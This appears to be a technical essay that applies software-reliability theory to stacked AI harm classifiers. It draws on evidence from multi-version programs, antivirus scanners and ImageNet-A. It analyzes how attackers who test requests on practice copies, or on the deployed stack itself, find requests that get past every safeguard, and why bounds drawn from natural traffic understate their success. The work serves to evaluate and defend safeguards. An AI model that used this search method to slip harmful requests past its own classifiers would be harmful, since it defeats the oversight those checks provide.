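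This covariance can't be negative. If two requests X and Y are drawn independently from Qₖ, whichever has the larger θ also has the larger θᵐ. The product (θ(X) − θ(Y)) · (θ(X)ᵐ − θ(Y)ᵐ) is therefore never negative, and its average is twice the covariance.

The difference is zero only if all the requests in Qₖ are equally difficult, because selecting with another copy then has no effect. Otherwise, the joint miss rate rises with each copy toward its value for the most difficult requests in Q. In the example, that value is 0.8² = 0.64, and with enough copies the attacker's selection approaches the all-hard profile.

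We can estimate the size of this effect from records of real software failures. Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, tabulate how many of 27 versions of a program failed together on each of a million random inputs, using data from an experiment by Knight and Leveson. We can use these counts to estimate E[θᵏ] for small k. Two versions picked at random both fail on about 0.0013% of the inputs. The estimate rises to 0.16% if we keep only inputs on which a third version fails, and to 0.72%, about 560 times the starting value, if we keep only those on which a third and a fourth fail. These figures come from reweighting recorded failures, since nobody attacked the programs. The last figure also depends on just 361 inputs on which at least four versions failed, and Lee and Eckhardt expect such estimates to vary considerably from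 one set of programmers to another.

The formula averages over all the copies an attacker might get, giving more weight to those that let more requests through. A single copy may be a poor guide to where the others fail. In the five-demand example from Littlewood and colleagues, Program 4 fails only on demand 5, which the other three programs handle correctly. Someone who practiced on Program 4 would learn to send demand 5 and succeed only against another Program 4.

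### What the attacker can test

The attacker may not have copies of everything in the stack. To see how much this matters, suppose the company builds classifiers A and B by different methods, with difficulty functions θA and θB. The methods complement each other well, so almost nothing is hard for both:

| Type of request | Share of natural harmful requests | θA | θB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.999% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
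| Hard for A | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Hard for B | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Hard for both | 0.001% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

On natural traffic, each classifier misses 0.50% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same request 0.0025% of the time. The actual joint miss rate is better, at 0.00154%, because the misses have negative covariance, which Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible in theory.

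Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same covariance equation to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. They thought a designer would be more likely to find low covariance there than in ordinary software, because the cues each detector uses can show which attacks it is likely to miss. They also pointed out that attackers control the mix of attacks. The following table shows how that control can affect A and B.

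| | Natural traffic | Selected on a copy of A | Selected on copies of A and B | Only requests hard for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's miss rate | 0.50% | 64% | 54% | 80% |
| B's miss rate | 0.50% | 0.31% | 54% | 80% |
| Independence product | 0.0025% | 0.20% | 29% | 64% |
| Joint miss rate | 0.0015% | 0.17% | 27% | 64% |

An attacker who practices on a copy of A alone needs about 200 tries for each request that gets past it. About 80% of the requests that get through are hard for A only, and B catches nearly all of these, so B's miss rate falls slightly. In general, selecting requests that get past one copy of A changes B's miss rate from E[θB] to E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)/E[θA], so it falls whenever the covariance is negative. But the joint miss rate rises about a hundredfold because A now misses 64% of what arrives, so B's miss rate alone is a misleading measure of the attack's effect.

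An attacker with a copy of each classifier keeps about one request in 65,000. Of those 65,000, only about 325 get past the copy of A and need testing on the copy of B. Requests that are hard for both classifiers go from one in 100,000 to 42% of what the attacker sends, and the joint miss rate reaches 27%. The attacker only needs to see whether a practice stack lets a request through, not which classifier blocked it, since a request gets through only if both copies miss it.

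The last column describes an attacker who already knows which requests are hard for both classifiers. The joint miss rate there is more than 40,000 times the natural rate. But the joint rate doesn't exceed the independence product in any of the four columns, so the misses of A and B are never positively correlated. The attacker has found the few requests on which both classifiers are weak, and can exploit them even though they are too rare to affect the natural average.

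Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, reached a comparable conclusion about industrial protection systems that run two diverse software channels. In that model, a successful attack instead adds new regions of failure to the software. The system's reliability may be more than ten times worse if attackers synchronize their attacks on the two channels than if the attacks are independent.

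### Practice copies and the deployed stack

A practice copy gives the attacker only indirect evidence about the deployed stack. A request that beat the copies will get past two fresh safeguards with probability θA(x)θB(x), which is at most 64% in the example. An attacker who can test requests on the deployed stack itself, or on an identical one, gets direct evidence. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, mention that attackers may buy an instance of a control system to study in their own lab. If a vendor ships the same trained classifier to every customer, an attacker can use any customer's classifier to learn exactly what all the others will do.

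If two finished classifiers each always give the same answer to the same request, each has a fixed failure set, the harmful requests it misses. A stack of the two misses exactly the requests in both sets, so its failure set is their overlap. Eckhardt and Lee observe that a program is totally unreliable if all arriving inputs belong to its failure set, and perfectly reliable if none do. The same is true of the stack. An attacker who finds one harmful request in the overlap can send it again and succeed every time, however rare that request is in natural traffic.

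Suppose every harmful request is equally difficult, with θ = 0.1. By Theorem 2 the misses are independent, so two classifiers have a joint miss rate of 1%. An attacker gains nothing by practicing on copies from the same process, because reweighting by a constant leaves the profile unchanged. But suppose the attacker can query the deployed pair, and both classifiers in it miss the same 1% of harmful requests, as they would on average. The attacker then needs about 100 random tries to find one of those requests, and can reuse it with a 100% success rate. An attacker without access to the deployed pair would still have a success rate of 1%.

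The Eckhardt-Lee equation assumes that nobody picks the request based on which versions the process happened to produce. Feedback from the deployed stack breaks that assumption, so the joint miss rate is no longer the average of θ² under any profile Q. This attacker cares about how long it takes to find the first request that every classifier misses. The natural joint miss rate helps to estimate that time only if the attacker searches at random, and the average correlation between the classifiers adds no further information.

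Littlewood and Strigini separate novel intrusions from repeated ones. Once intruders discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the rate of intrusions after the discovery is a poor measure of how hard the hole was to find. They suggest the average time to the first successful intrusion as a simple measure of security.

The operator could also keep changing the stack. Hamlet and Mayo, in *Modeling and Analysis of the Impact of Diversity in Digital Circuits*, model a moving target, where the defender modifies the system after every attempt and the attacker must succeed at least m times within n tries. If the operator replaced both classifiers with fresh draws after each request, a request that had worked once would work again with probability θA(x)θB(x). That probability is 64% for a request that is hard for both classifiers, but 0.08% for one that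 is hard only for A and got past the original B by chance. So replacement protects mainly against requests that got through by chance.

### How much effort the search takes

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends, where reliability engineers would use time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, which shows nothing about how well it would resist. Effort can include money, time and skill, and it explicitly covers what an attacker learns offline or on an entirely different system. Practice copies therefore count. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the paper's security function is

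R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e.

If an attacker draws requests at random against a fixed pair of classifiers, the pair's chance of surviving n tries is R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a request falls in the overlap and each try takes one unit of effort. With p = 0.0000154, the pair has an 86% chance of surviving 10,000 tries, a 37% chance of surviving 65,000, and a 5% chance of surviving 200,000. Halving the overlap doubles the number of tries the attacker needs for the same chance of success. The 1993 paper also raises the question of whether R(e) must fall to zero as effort grows without limit. For this pair it does, and it would stay at 1 only if the overlap were empty.

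Real attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and Littlewood and colleagues (1993) describe two tendencies that have opposite effects on their success rate. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so the chance of success per unit of effort should fall as the good ideas run out. But they also learn from failed attempts, which should make later ones more likely to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues leave open which tendency dominates and suggest finding out by having "tame" attackers attack a test system. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed this up in *Towards operational measures of computer security* with two experiments on how to measure the effort and reward of attacks.

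Gashi and colleagues analyze a case where a probability model of the attacker's effort is easy to justify. An industrial controller receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and takes a majority vote, so an attacker who wants to forge a reading must find the keys to two channels. The attacker tries keys at random from a limited set. If all channels share one key, searching a fraction τ of the set succeeds with probability τ. If the keys differ, the same number of tries finds two of them with probability of about τ²/2, as long as there are fewer tries than keys in the set.

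How much different keys help depends on the chance of success the attacker will accept. Compared with a shared key, they require ten times as much effort for a 2% chance, about three times as much for a 20% chance, and only twice as much for certainty. Gashi and colleagues conclude that different keys substantially strengthen protection that is already fairly strong but add very little to weak protection. The same was true of the second classifier in the three-class example.

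An attacker can find keys one at a time, keeping each while searching for the next, so the efforts add up, but a harmful request has to get past every safeguard in the stack at once. In the two-method example, random search takes about 200 tries to beat A, another 200 to beat B, and 65,000 to find one request that beats both. If progress against A carried over completely to the work on B, as it does with keys, the total would be nearer 400 tries. An operator who quotes the 65,000 is assuming that no progress carries over, and can't confirm that from the miss rates.

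A second attacker who works like the first adds less than we would expect if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that the choice of input and the choice of program are interchangeable in their model, so a result about several program versions has a counterpart about several environments. Suppose an attacker fails 90% of the time against strong stacks and 10% of the time against weak ones, and half of all stacks are strong. One attacker fails against a random stack 50% of the time. Two who work separately against the same random stack both fail 41% of the time, compared with the 25% we would get by multiplying. The 1993 paper raises the possibility that cooperating attackers could reduce this overlap by deliberately working in different ways, just as a project manager might force two teams to use different methods.

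### Objections to applying the model to attackers

One objection is that attack inputs may have zero natural probability. Reweighting multiplies Q(x) by θ(x)ᵏ, so a request with Q(x) = 0 stays at zero however many copies the attacker has. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 1993 that an attacker's role is sometimes to invent what nobody had thought of, which either enlarges the space of possible inputs or drastically shifts the probabilities over it.

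The objection is correct about natural traffic. Suppose there is a fourth class of request with θ = 0.95 that nobody sends naturally, and 1% of the requests an attacker tries belong to it. After selection on one practice copy, the joint miss rate is then 67%, compared with the 12% calculated from natural traffic, and the attacker needs only 73 tries per surviving request. The formula still works if Q is the distribution of requests that the attacker tries, including invented ones, but we can no longer fill in the numbers from natural traffic. A calculation based on natural traffic applies only to an attacker who selects among existing requests, and one who also invents harder requests may do much better.

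Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies when an attacker acts on purpose, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. Even a deliberate attack may be unpredictable to the owner in its timing and form. The assumption of a fixed profile is harder to defend, because attackers drop ideas that fail and take up new ones. The 1993 paper concludes that security will never have the fixed profile that reliability engineers rely on. A joint miss rate measured under attack therefore holds for a particular attacker at a particular stage of the search, and is likely to go out of date.

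An input that beats one safeguard may be easy for another to catch. This happens with A and B, and the effect can be stronger than in that example. Suppose half of harmful requests have θA = 0.8 and θB = 0, and the other half have θA = 0.1 and θB = 0.9. Without selection, the joint miss rate is 4.5%. Selecting inputs that beat a copy of A favors the first half, which B always catches, so the joint miss rate falls to 1%. The proof that practice never hurts the attacker therefore applies to safeguards from a single process, but not to practice on one part of a mixed stack.

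It does extend to practice on the whole stack. If the attacker keeps only requests that beat a copy of A and a copy of B, the joint miss rate becomes E[(θAθB)²]/E[θAθB]. This can't be lower than E[θAθB], the rate without selection, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. In the example just given, selection doubles the joint miss rate to 9%. Mixing methods therefore helps most against attackers who can't get a copy of every part.

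Kamhoua's *Survivability in Cyberspace Using Diverse Replicas* gives another reason to think shared weaknesses may matter less than they seem to. In its game-theoretic model of a system with several replicas, the attacker is sometimes less likely to exploit vulnerabilities that affect more of the replicas. The reweighting model can't produce this result, because its attacker uses anything that gets through and never considers how the defender will respond. But since the result holds only sometimes, it is a weak reason to leave a known overlap in place.

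The last objection is that disguising a request may spoil its harmful use. If the disguise confuses the main AI model as much as it confuses the safeguards, the attacker gets past them but receives a useless answer. If the disguised request no longer asks for anything harmful, letting it through isn't a miss. The 1993 paper allows for this by assigning each breach a reward, since some breaches are worth more to an attacker than others, but it has no data on how large the rewards are.

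We can add usefulness to the three-class example by assuming that the main model gives a useful answer to every plain request that reaches it, 60% of moderate ones, and 20% of hard ones. The probability that both classifiers miss a request and the answer is useful is then 0.0002 on natural traffic and 0.128 under the all-hard profile. The second is about 630 times the first, compared with 840 times when we ignored usefulness. The ratio changes so little because most of the joint misses on natural traffic were also hard requests, so the 20% rate applies to them too.

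Suppose instead that hard requests never get a useful answer. An attacker who checks the answers would then switch to moderate requests. The two classifiers jointly miss 0.25% of these, and 60% of those misses give a useful answer, so the attacker succeeds on 0.15% of moderate requests. This is far below 12.8%, so spoiled requests would be a real protection, but it is still about twenty times the corresponding rate on natural traffic.

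## Evidence from software versions, malware detectors and image classifiers

Most of the numbers so far were invented. Whether they are realistic depends on three questions: how much harder some inputs are than others, whether the same inputs are hard for separately built systems, and whether inputs chosen to defeat one system also defeat others. Much of the evidence comes from fields older than AI safeguards. Separately written programs provide evidence on the first two questions, and photographs that fooled one image classifier provide evidence on the third. Malware detectors are closer in purpose to AI safeguards because people build them to stop deliberate attacks.

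### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

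Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson found that this count was about 100 standard deviations higher than the individual failure rates would predict if the programs failed independently. Their statistic implies an expected count of about 126, roughly a tenth of the actual count.

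That factor of ten understates the effect on a pair of versions. A test on which eight versions fail counts only once among the 1,255, but it contains 28 pairs that failed together. The published figures give 4,550 such joint failures, 36 times the roughly 128 expected if versions failed independently. Even so, when one randomly chosen version failed, a different one also failed only 1.8% of the time, so a system that needed just one of the two to be right would have failed about 54 times less often than a single version.

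Some pairs did much worse than this average. Version 8 failed on 323 tests, and version 20, written at the other university, failed on every one of them, so adding version 20 to version 8 would have gained nothing. Versions 7 and 22 never failed together, even though version 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault affected versions from both universities, so the distance between the programmers didn't prevent shared faults.

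Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same test only eight times. Different mistakes can also make programs fail together. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes two dissimilar faults in a NASA experiment that caused many simultaneous failures, because both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed. A company therefore can't calculate its joint miss rate by comparing its two labeling teams' mistakes, and has to run both classifiers on the same requests.

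The results also depend on the choice of test cases, each of which represented an unusual event on the radar. Knight and Leveson estimated that if the program ran once a second and such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million events would correspond to about twenty years of use. If the 599 routine executions between events never cause a failure, including them leaves the number of joint failures at 4,550 but reduces the number predicted by independence to about 0.2. The ratio of observed to predicted joint failures then rises from 36 to more than 20,000, while the chance that a second version fails along with the first stays at 1.8%.

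### How far the result generalizes

Critics questioned whether students could stand in for professional developers. Knight and Leveson answered that many of their students had already worked as professionals, and that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. They also replied to advocates of multi-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they complained of inaccurate statements about their work. They said they didn't know whether their original result would extend to other programs.

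Bishop gives a more technical reason for caution. The launch program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any of them is true. An error in one condition can therefore affect the output only when all the other conditions are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, so errors in two programs tend to become visible on the same inputs even if the errors themselves are independent. Bishop suggests that the launch problem may be close to a worst case for this effect. The effect is still a form of varying difficulty, since some inputs expose faults and others hide them, but a program with a different structure might show much less of it.

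Other experiments found dependence where there was little scope for such masking. In the NASA experiment, which produced 20 versions of an inertial guidance program, three versions voting together failed on average only four times less often than one version. Results again varied widely, with 60% to 80% of the triples masking every failure, depending on the operating mode. A later flight-control experiment, with better programs and fewer common faults, reduced failures by an average factor of about 13. These figures are for majority voting, so they can't be compared directly with the factor of 54 for a pair in which one correct version is enough.

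Bishop also reports that in an experiment on reactor shutdown software, 12 of the 104 known faults came from the specification before acceptance testing, and 10 of the remaining 18 did afterwards. Testing had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the specification faults, which separate teams are most likely to share. Harm classifiers could likewise end up with a larger proportion of shared faults if their developers fix the mistakes that are easy to notice but leave the gaps in the written policy.

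### The difficulty function in large populations

Twenty-seven programs are too few to estimate θ(x) well for individual inputs. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Van der Meulen (2008) used a collection of more than 2.5 million programs from the Online Judge, a programming competition website. People around the world had written them to over 1,500 specifications. For most of the problems he studied, he ran the submitted programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. The share of programs that fail on an input estimates its difficulty, θ(x).

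For one short exercise, the "3n+1" problem, 8,069 first submissions were incorrect. They fell into 1,012 groups, and the programs in each group failed on exactly the same inputs. Most groups contained few programs, and a few common bugs largely determined the shape of the difficulty function θ. That shape changed as people corrected their programs, so θ was not fixed even for a single exercise.

One analysis in the thesis covered more than six thousand programs for a simple problem. Difficulty varied fairly little across inputs, so pairs of programs were expected to do nearly as well as independence predicts. This is evidence against assuming strong dependence everywhere. More generally, Van der Meulen found that unreliable programs failed nearly independently, and that failures became more correlated as programs became more reliable.

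Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since high failure rates keep the ratio of the joint failure rate to the independence product low even for identical programs. For reliable programs, van der Meulen found that using a pair instead of a single version reduced the probability of undetected failure by about two orders of magnitude on average. This large benefit is similar in size to the 54-fold gain in the Knight-Leveson data, but well below the 100,000-fold gain expected if programs that each fail on one input in 100,000 failed independently.

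The same collection provides a test of forced diversity. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) first studied 36,123 programs for one specification, then 89,402 programs for 60 specifications. Pairing programs in different languages helped only slightly. The languages were C, C++ and Pascal, which are fairly similar. The only striking difference the thesis found in the faults was that Pascal programmers made hardly any mistakes in a kind of loop that C and C++ programmers often got wrong. An obvious difference in method may therefore change θ on only a few inputs.

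These were also short exercises, and people could resubmit after the website marked their answer wrong. Few other sources could provide so many versions, because writing N programs used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have greatly reduced this cost and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

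### Malware scanners and intrusion detectors

The programs in these experiments faced random inputs or fixed sets of tests. Malware comes from people who want it to work, so antivirus products face something closer to an attack profile. Researchers at City University London first published on combinations of these products in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009). *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) analyzed 1,599 malware samples that had been sent to 32 antivirus products. The samples were collected over 178 days by honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Because every product examined the same samples, the results can show how often two products miss the same one, which can't be worked out from their separate detection rates.

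Algaith (2019), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth*, extended this work to intrusion detectors and to tools that search source code for vulnerabilities. For the intrusion detectors, she compared nine deployments and all 36 possible pairs, using successful attacks and harmless traffic on three web applications. Pairs of detectors that worked in different ways detected significantly more attacks than single detectors, with a smaller increase in false alarms. This gain shows that the detectors didn't all miss the same attacks, but not that they failed independently, since even strongly correlated detectors can each catch attacks the other misses.

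*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found in simulations that using several scanners substantially improved detection, and that the optimal number was between three and seven. Its case study also found that hard-to-detect malware had a large effect on risk. We would expect these results if some malware is harder to detect than the rest, because the first few scanners would catch most of what any scanner can catch, and the remaining malware would be hard for all of them.

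It is less clear how well these studies represent a deliberate attack on a stack. A honeypot collects whatever attackers happen to send. Some attackers may have tested their malware on popular scanners first, while others may have reused old files that most scanners already recognized. Nobody chose the samples to defeat the particular combinations of scanners that the researchers later evaluated, so the joint miss rate could be much higher against an attacker who chose samples that way.

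Attackers can also practice on VirusTotal, a web service that checks a submitted file with many antivirus products at once. In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, Algaith, Gashi and colleagues tested nine products on 3,605 malware samples collected over 31 days in 2013, and compared each vendor's version on VirusTotal with its full product. They report that, surprisingly, the VirusTotal version usually detected more. An attacker who practiced there would often have been testing against a stricter scanner than the one on the victim's computer. Vendors can't rely on differences between the public and deployed versions for protection, because those differences may help the attacker.

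### Photographs that fooled one classifier

The clearest test of whether inputs selected to fool some systems also fool others comes from image recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong. They downloaded images of 200 kinds of objects and animals and ran them through two classifiers that used ResNet-50, a common design. They discarded an image if either classifier recognized any of ten crops of it or gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence. They then limited how many images could show the same confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and selected clear images by hand.

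For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The two classifiers left 8,925 of them, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80. The complete dataset has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually do at least that well on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, classifiers that had played no part in the selection did far worse:

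| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 first trained to recognize scenes | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 first trained on about ten times as much data | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

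The two networks used to select the images served much like practice copies of the new ResNet-50, whose error rate rose from at most about 10% on normal images to almost 98% on the selected ones. We can limit how often two classifiers fail together without knowing which images each got wrong. The new ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are each right on about 2.2% of the selected images, so they are both wrong on at least 95.7%. On normal images, each is wrong at most about 10% of the time, so both are wrong on at most about 10%.

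The two best classifiers in the table do better together, but not by much. Even if they were never right on the same image, they would classify only 50.6% of the images correctly between them. Both therefore fail on at least 49.4% of the images, and a stack of the two would get those wrong. Depending on how their errors correlate, that share could be as high as 71.8%, and it would be about 56% if the errors were independent.

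Some of the drop in accuracy could come from using photographs from Flickr and similar websites, which differ from the images the classifiers trained on. But the two networks used for selection removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so most pictures from those sources were not especially hard. The selection was also much stricter than keeping every image one classifier gets wrong, and people made the final choice. We therefore can't use the previous section's formula for practice copies to work out how much of the effect each step caused.

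Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network on scenes and then adapted it to the usual object labels, and its accuracy was only 1.6%. This result is especially relevant to separately built safeguards because other researchers had argued that scene classifiers learn different internal features from object classifiers, which might make their errors less correlated. Yet training on different data did not keep this network from failing on nearly all the images. Changing the design helped more, though even the transformer failed on most of them.

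Many ImageNet-A images that were hard for one generation of classifiers were no longer hard for the next. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) evaluated 962 models on ImageNet-A, and 801 of them scored below 30%. But among models with more than 80% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose rapidly, apparently mainly because of model size. ImageNet-A is therefore good evidence that systems built around the same time can share weaknesses, but it shows little about how long those weaknesses last.

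### When selection carries over poorly

Inputs that defeat one system don't always defeat others. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their ImageNet-A photographs with better-known adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by slightly changing an image's pixels. Earlier research had found that most of these transfer only between models of the same family. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that text datasets filtered against one language model had not reliably transferred even to weaker models. For example, text that defeated BERT, a language model from 2018, did not reliably defeat the older GPT-1. One possible reason is that the text filters removed only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A kept only the hardest.

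Choosing inputs that one model gets wrong can select both inputs that are hard for most models and inputs that exploit a peculiarity of that model. Only the first kind carries over to other models. The same uncertainty applies to datasets such as Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*, for which people wrote new text examples to defeat a particular model. With feedback from that model, a writer may find a general weakness or just a quirk. The model's failures alone don't show which, because the writer was trying to cause them.

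A common criticism of such datasets as benchmarks is that they penalize the model used for selection more than others. In ImageNet-A, the extra penalty on the exact networks used seems small compared with the general difficulty of the images. Those networks should score zero, because the researchers discarded every image those networks classified correctly, but a freshly trained network of the same design scored only 2.2%. The transformer's 28.2% is harder to interpret. The transformer may be a better classifier, or the selection may have favored images that are hard for ResNets in particular, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

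The penalty could reverse a ranking of safeguards. Suppose 2% of harmful requests are hard, and no safeguard misses the rest. Safeguard A misses half of the hard ones, and safeguard B misses 80% of them, independently of A. A is better because its natural miss rate is 1%, compared with 1.6% for B. If a red team collects harmful requests that get past A and tests both safeguards on them, A misses 100% and B misses 80%, so B appears to be better.

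The test gives B's conditional miss rate, 80%, but it can't show which safeguard is better on its own. If the red team had instead selected requests using a third safeguard that also misses only hard requests, A would miss 50% and B 80%, which ranks them correctly. The choice of third safeguard also matters, because one that shares A's base model, for example, may let through requests that exploit that model's weaknesses, and A would again look worse than it is.

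## What natural traffic can and cannot show about joint failure

A red team that selects requests against one of two safeguards can rank the two in the wrong order, so a developer may prefer to test on requests that nobody selected. Suppose the company with two classifiers collects 3,000 harmful requests from natural traffic, runs both classifiers on all of them, and finds none that both miss. The company would like to conclude that the two will rarely fail together in use.

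There is a standard bound for this. If the joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in N independent requests is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% for N = 3,000 gives

(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no joint misses. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.1%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, and for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. Littlewood and colleagues say that 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in a thousand requires about 4,600 failure-free tests, and that one in ten thousand requires 46,000. Nuclear engineers run tests on this scale. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the computerized protection system at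 the Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand.

The bound depends only on whether the whole stack fails, so it needs no assumption about how the classifiers' misses correlate, but it supports a weaker claim. In the three-class example of plain, moderate and hard requests, each classifier misses 0.42% of natural harmful requests, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimated joint miss rate of 0.0018%. To support that figure directly, the company would need to observe about 170,000 such requests without a joint miss.

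In that example, a sample of 3,000 natural requests contains about three hard ones. An average of 2.3 requests per sample would get past both classifiers, so the chance of seeing no joint miss is about 10%. A third of the samples with no joint miss contain no hard requests. The company's claim would still be true, because the joint miss rate on natural traffic is 0.076%. But the same two classifiers let through 38% of requests under the mixed attack and 64% when every request is hard.

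### The premises behind the bound

To get from "no joint misses in this sample" to "few joint misses in use", the company needs four premises:

1. The sample follows the same profile as the requests that will arrive in use.
2. The requests are independent draws from that profile.
3. Someone recognizes every joint miss in the sample.
4. The profile stays the same after the test.

Bishop and Povyakalo list similar conditions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and explain why a nuclear protection system can satisfy some of them. Its software normally starts from the same state after each reactor shutdown, which keeps the tests independent. Failures are also easy to recognize because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down.

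An attacker violates the first premise by sending requests in different proportions than ordinary users do. A larger sample of natural traffic doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise for ordinary users' mix of requests, not the attacker's.

Even without an attacker, the requests may not be independent tests. Suppose the 3,000 requests consist of 300 groups of ten near-copies, and the classifiers treat all ten in a group alike. The company has then effectively run 300 tests, and the bound is 1%. Two papers address doubts about independence with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the desired bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this method to tests that may be correlated, and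 *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets the assessor give some weight to positive correlation and some to negative. These methods could make the company's claim about natural traffic more cautious, but they can't predict what an attacker will send.

An attacker's requests depend on each other more strongly because the attacker chooses each one based on earlier results, rewording requests that were blocked and repeating those that succeeded.

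The third premise is harder to meet for harm classifiers than for a reactor, because nobody gets an alert when both classifiers let a request through. Comparing the classifiers with each other doesn't solve this. Popov and Littlewood analyze back-to-back testing, in which developers run several versions of a program on the same inputs and look for disagreements. This can overlook a failure that all the versions share. In the worst case, where every coincident failure is identical, it improves the individual versions but not the system. Two harm classifiers are always in that worst case, because a classifier can miss a harmful request only by allowing it. Comparing them can therefore reveal a miss only when one of them caught the request.

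The company also can't draw its sample only from requests that its safeguards blocked, since that would exclude every joint miss. Reviewers also have to read traffic that the safeguards allowed. If one request in a thousand is harmful, they must label about three million to get a random sample with 3,000 harmful ones. They will also make mistakes. If they recognize only a fifth of the requests that both classifiers miss, finding none supports a bound of about 0.5% instead of 0.1%. An attacker's disguise may lower that fraction further, because wording that hides a request's purpose from a classifier can also hide it from a tired reviewer.

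*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends handling uncertain records cautiously. In an example where each of two failures could be either of two kinds, it calculates the confidence for every possible split and keeps the lowest. Similarly, a company unsure about two requests in its sample could count both as joint misses, which would raise its 95% bound from 0.1% to 0.21%.

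*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) calls the fourth premise, a steady state, unreasonably strong even without an attacker. It proposes monitoring the profile during operation and updating the risk estimate when the profile changes. One of its strategies keeps the estimated risk constant by adding tests, possibly without end. This is reasonable when the environment changes slowly. But an attacker may switch to a new kind of request in an afternoon, and monitoring detects the change only after the first such requests have arrived.

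### How far the bound can rise

If we can limit how much the profile changes, a bound from natural traffic still says something about attacks. Write Q(x) for the natural probability of a request and Q′(x) for its probability under attack, and suppose that no request is more than M times as likely under attack:

Q′(x) ≤ M · Q(x) for every x.

The joint miss rate is the total probability of the requests that both classifiers miss. Each request's probability grows at most M-fold, so the total does too.

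In the three-class example, the mixed attack raises the share of hard requests from 0.1% to 60%, a 600-fold increase. Moderate requests become about six times as common and plain ones become rarer, so M = 600 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 60%. The true rate under that attack is 38%, so the bound holds but is too high to be reassuring. Under the all-hard profile, M is 1,000 and the bound reaches 100%.

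To claim a joint miss rate of at most 1% under the mixed attack, the company would need to see no joint misses in about 180,000 natural requests. The two classifiers in the example would both miss about 137 requests in a sample that large, so the company would correctly conclude that it can't make the claim.

These values of M assume that attackers choose among hard requests in the same proportions as ordinary users do. But the inequality has to hold for each request, and an attacker who knows one request that gets through can send only that one. If that request has a natural probability of one in a billion, M is a billion. If it never occurs naturally, M is infinite, and a natural sample of any size with no joint misses is compatible with a joint miss rate of 100% on the attacker's requests.

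#### Bounds for a different mix of classes

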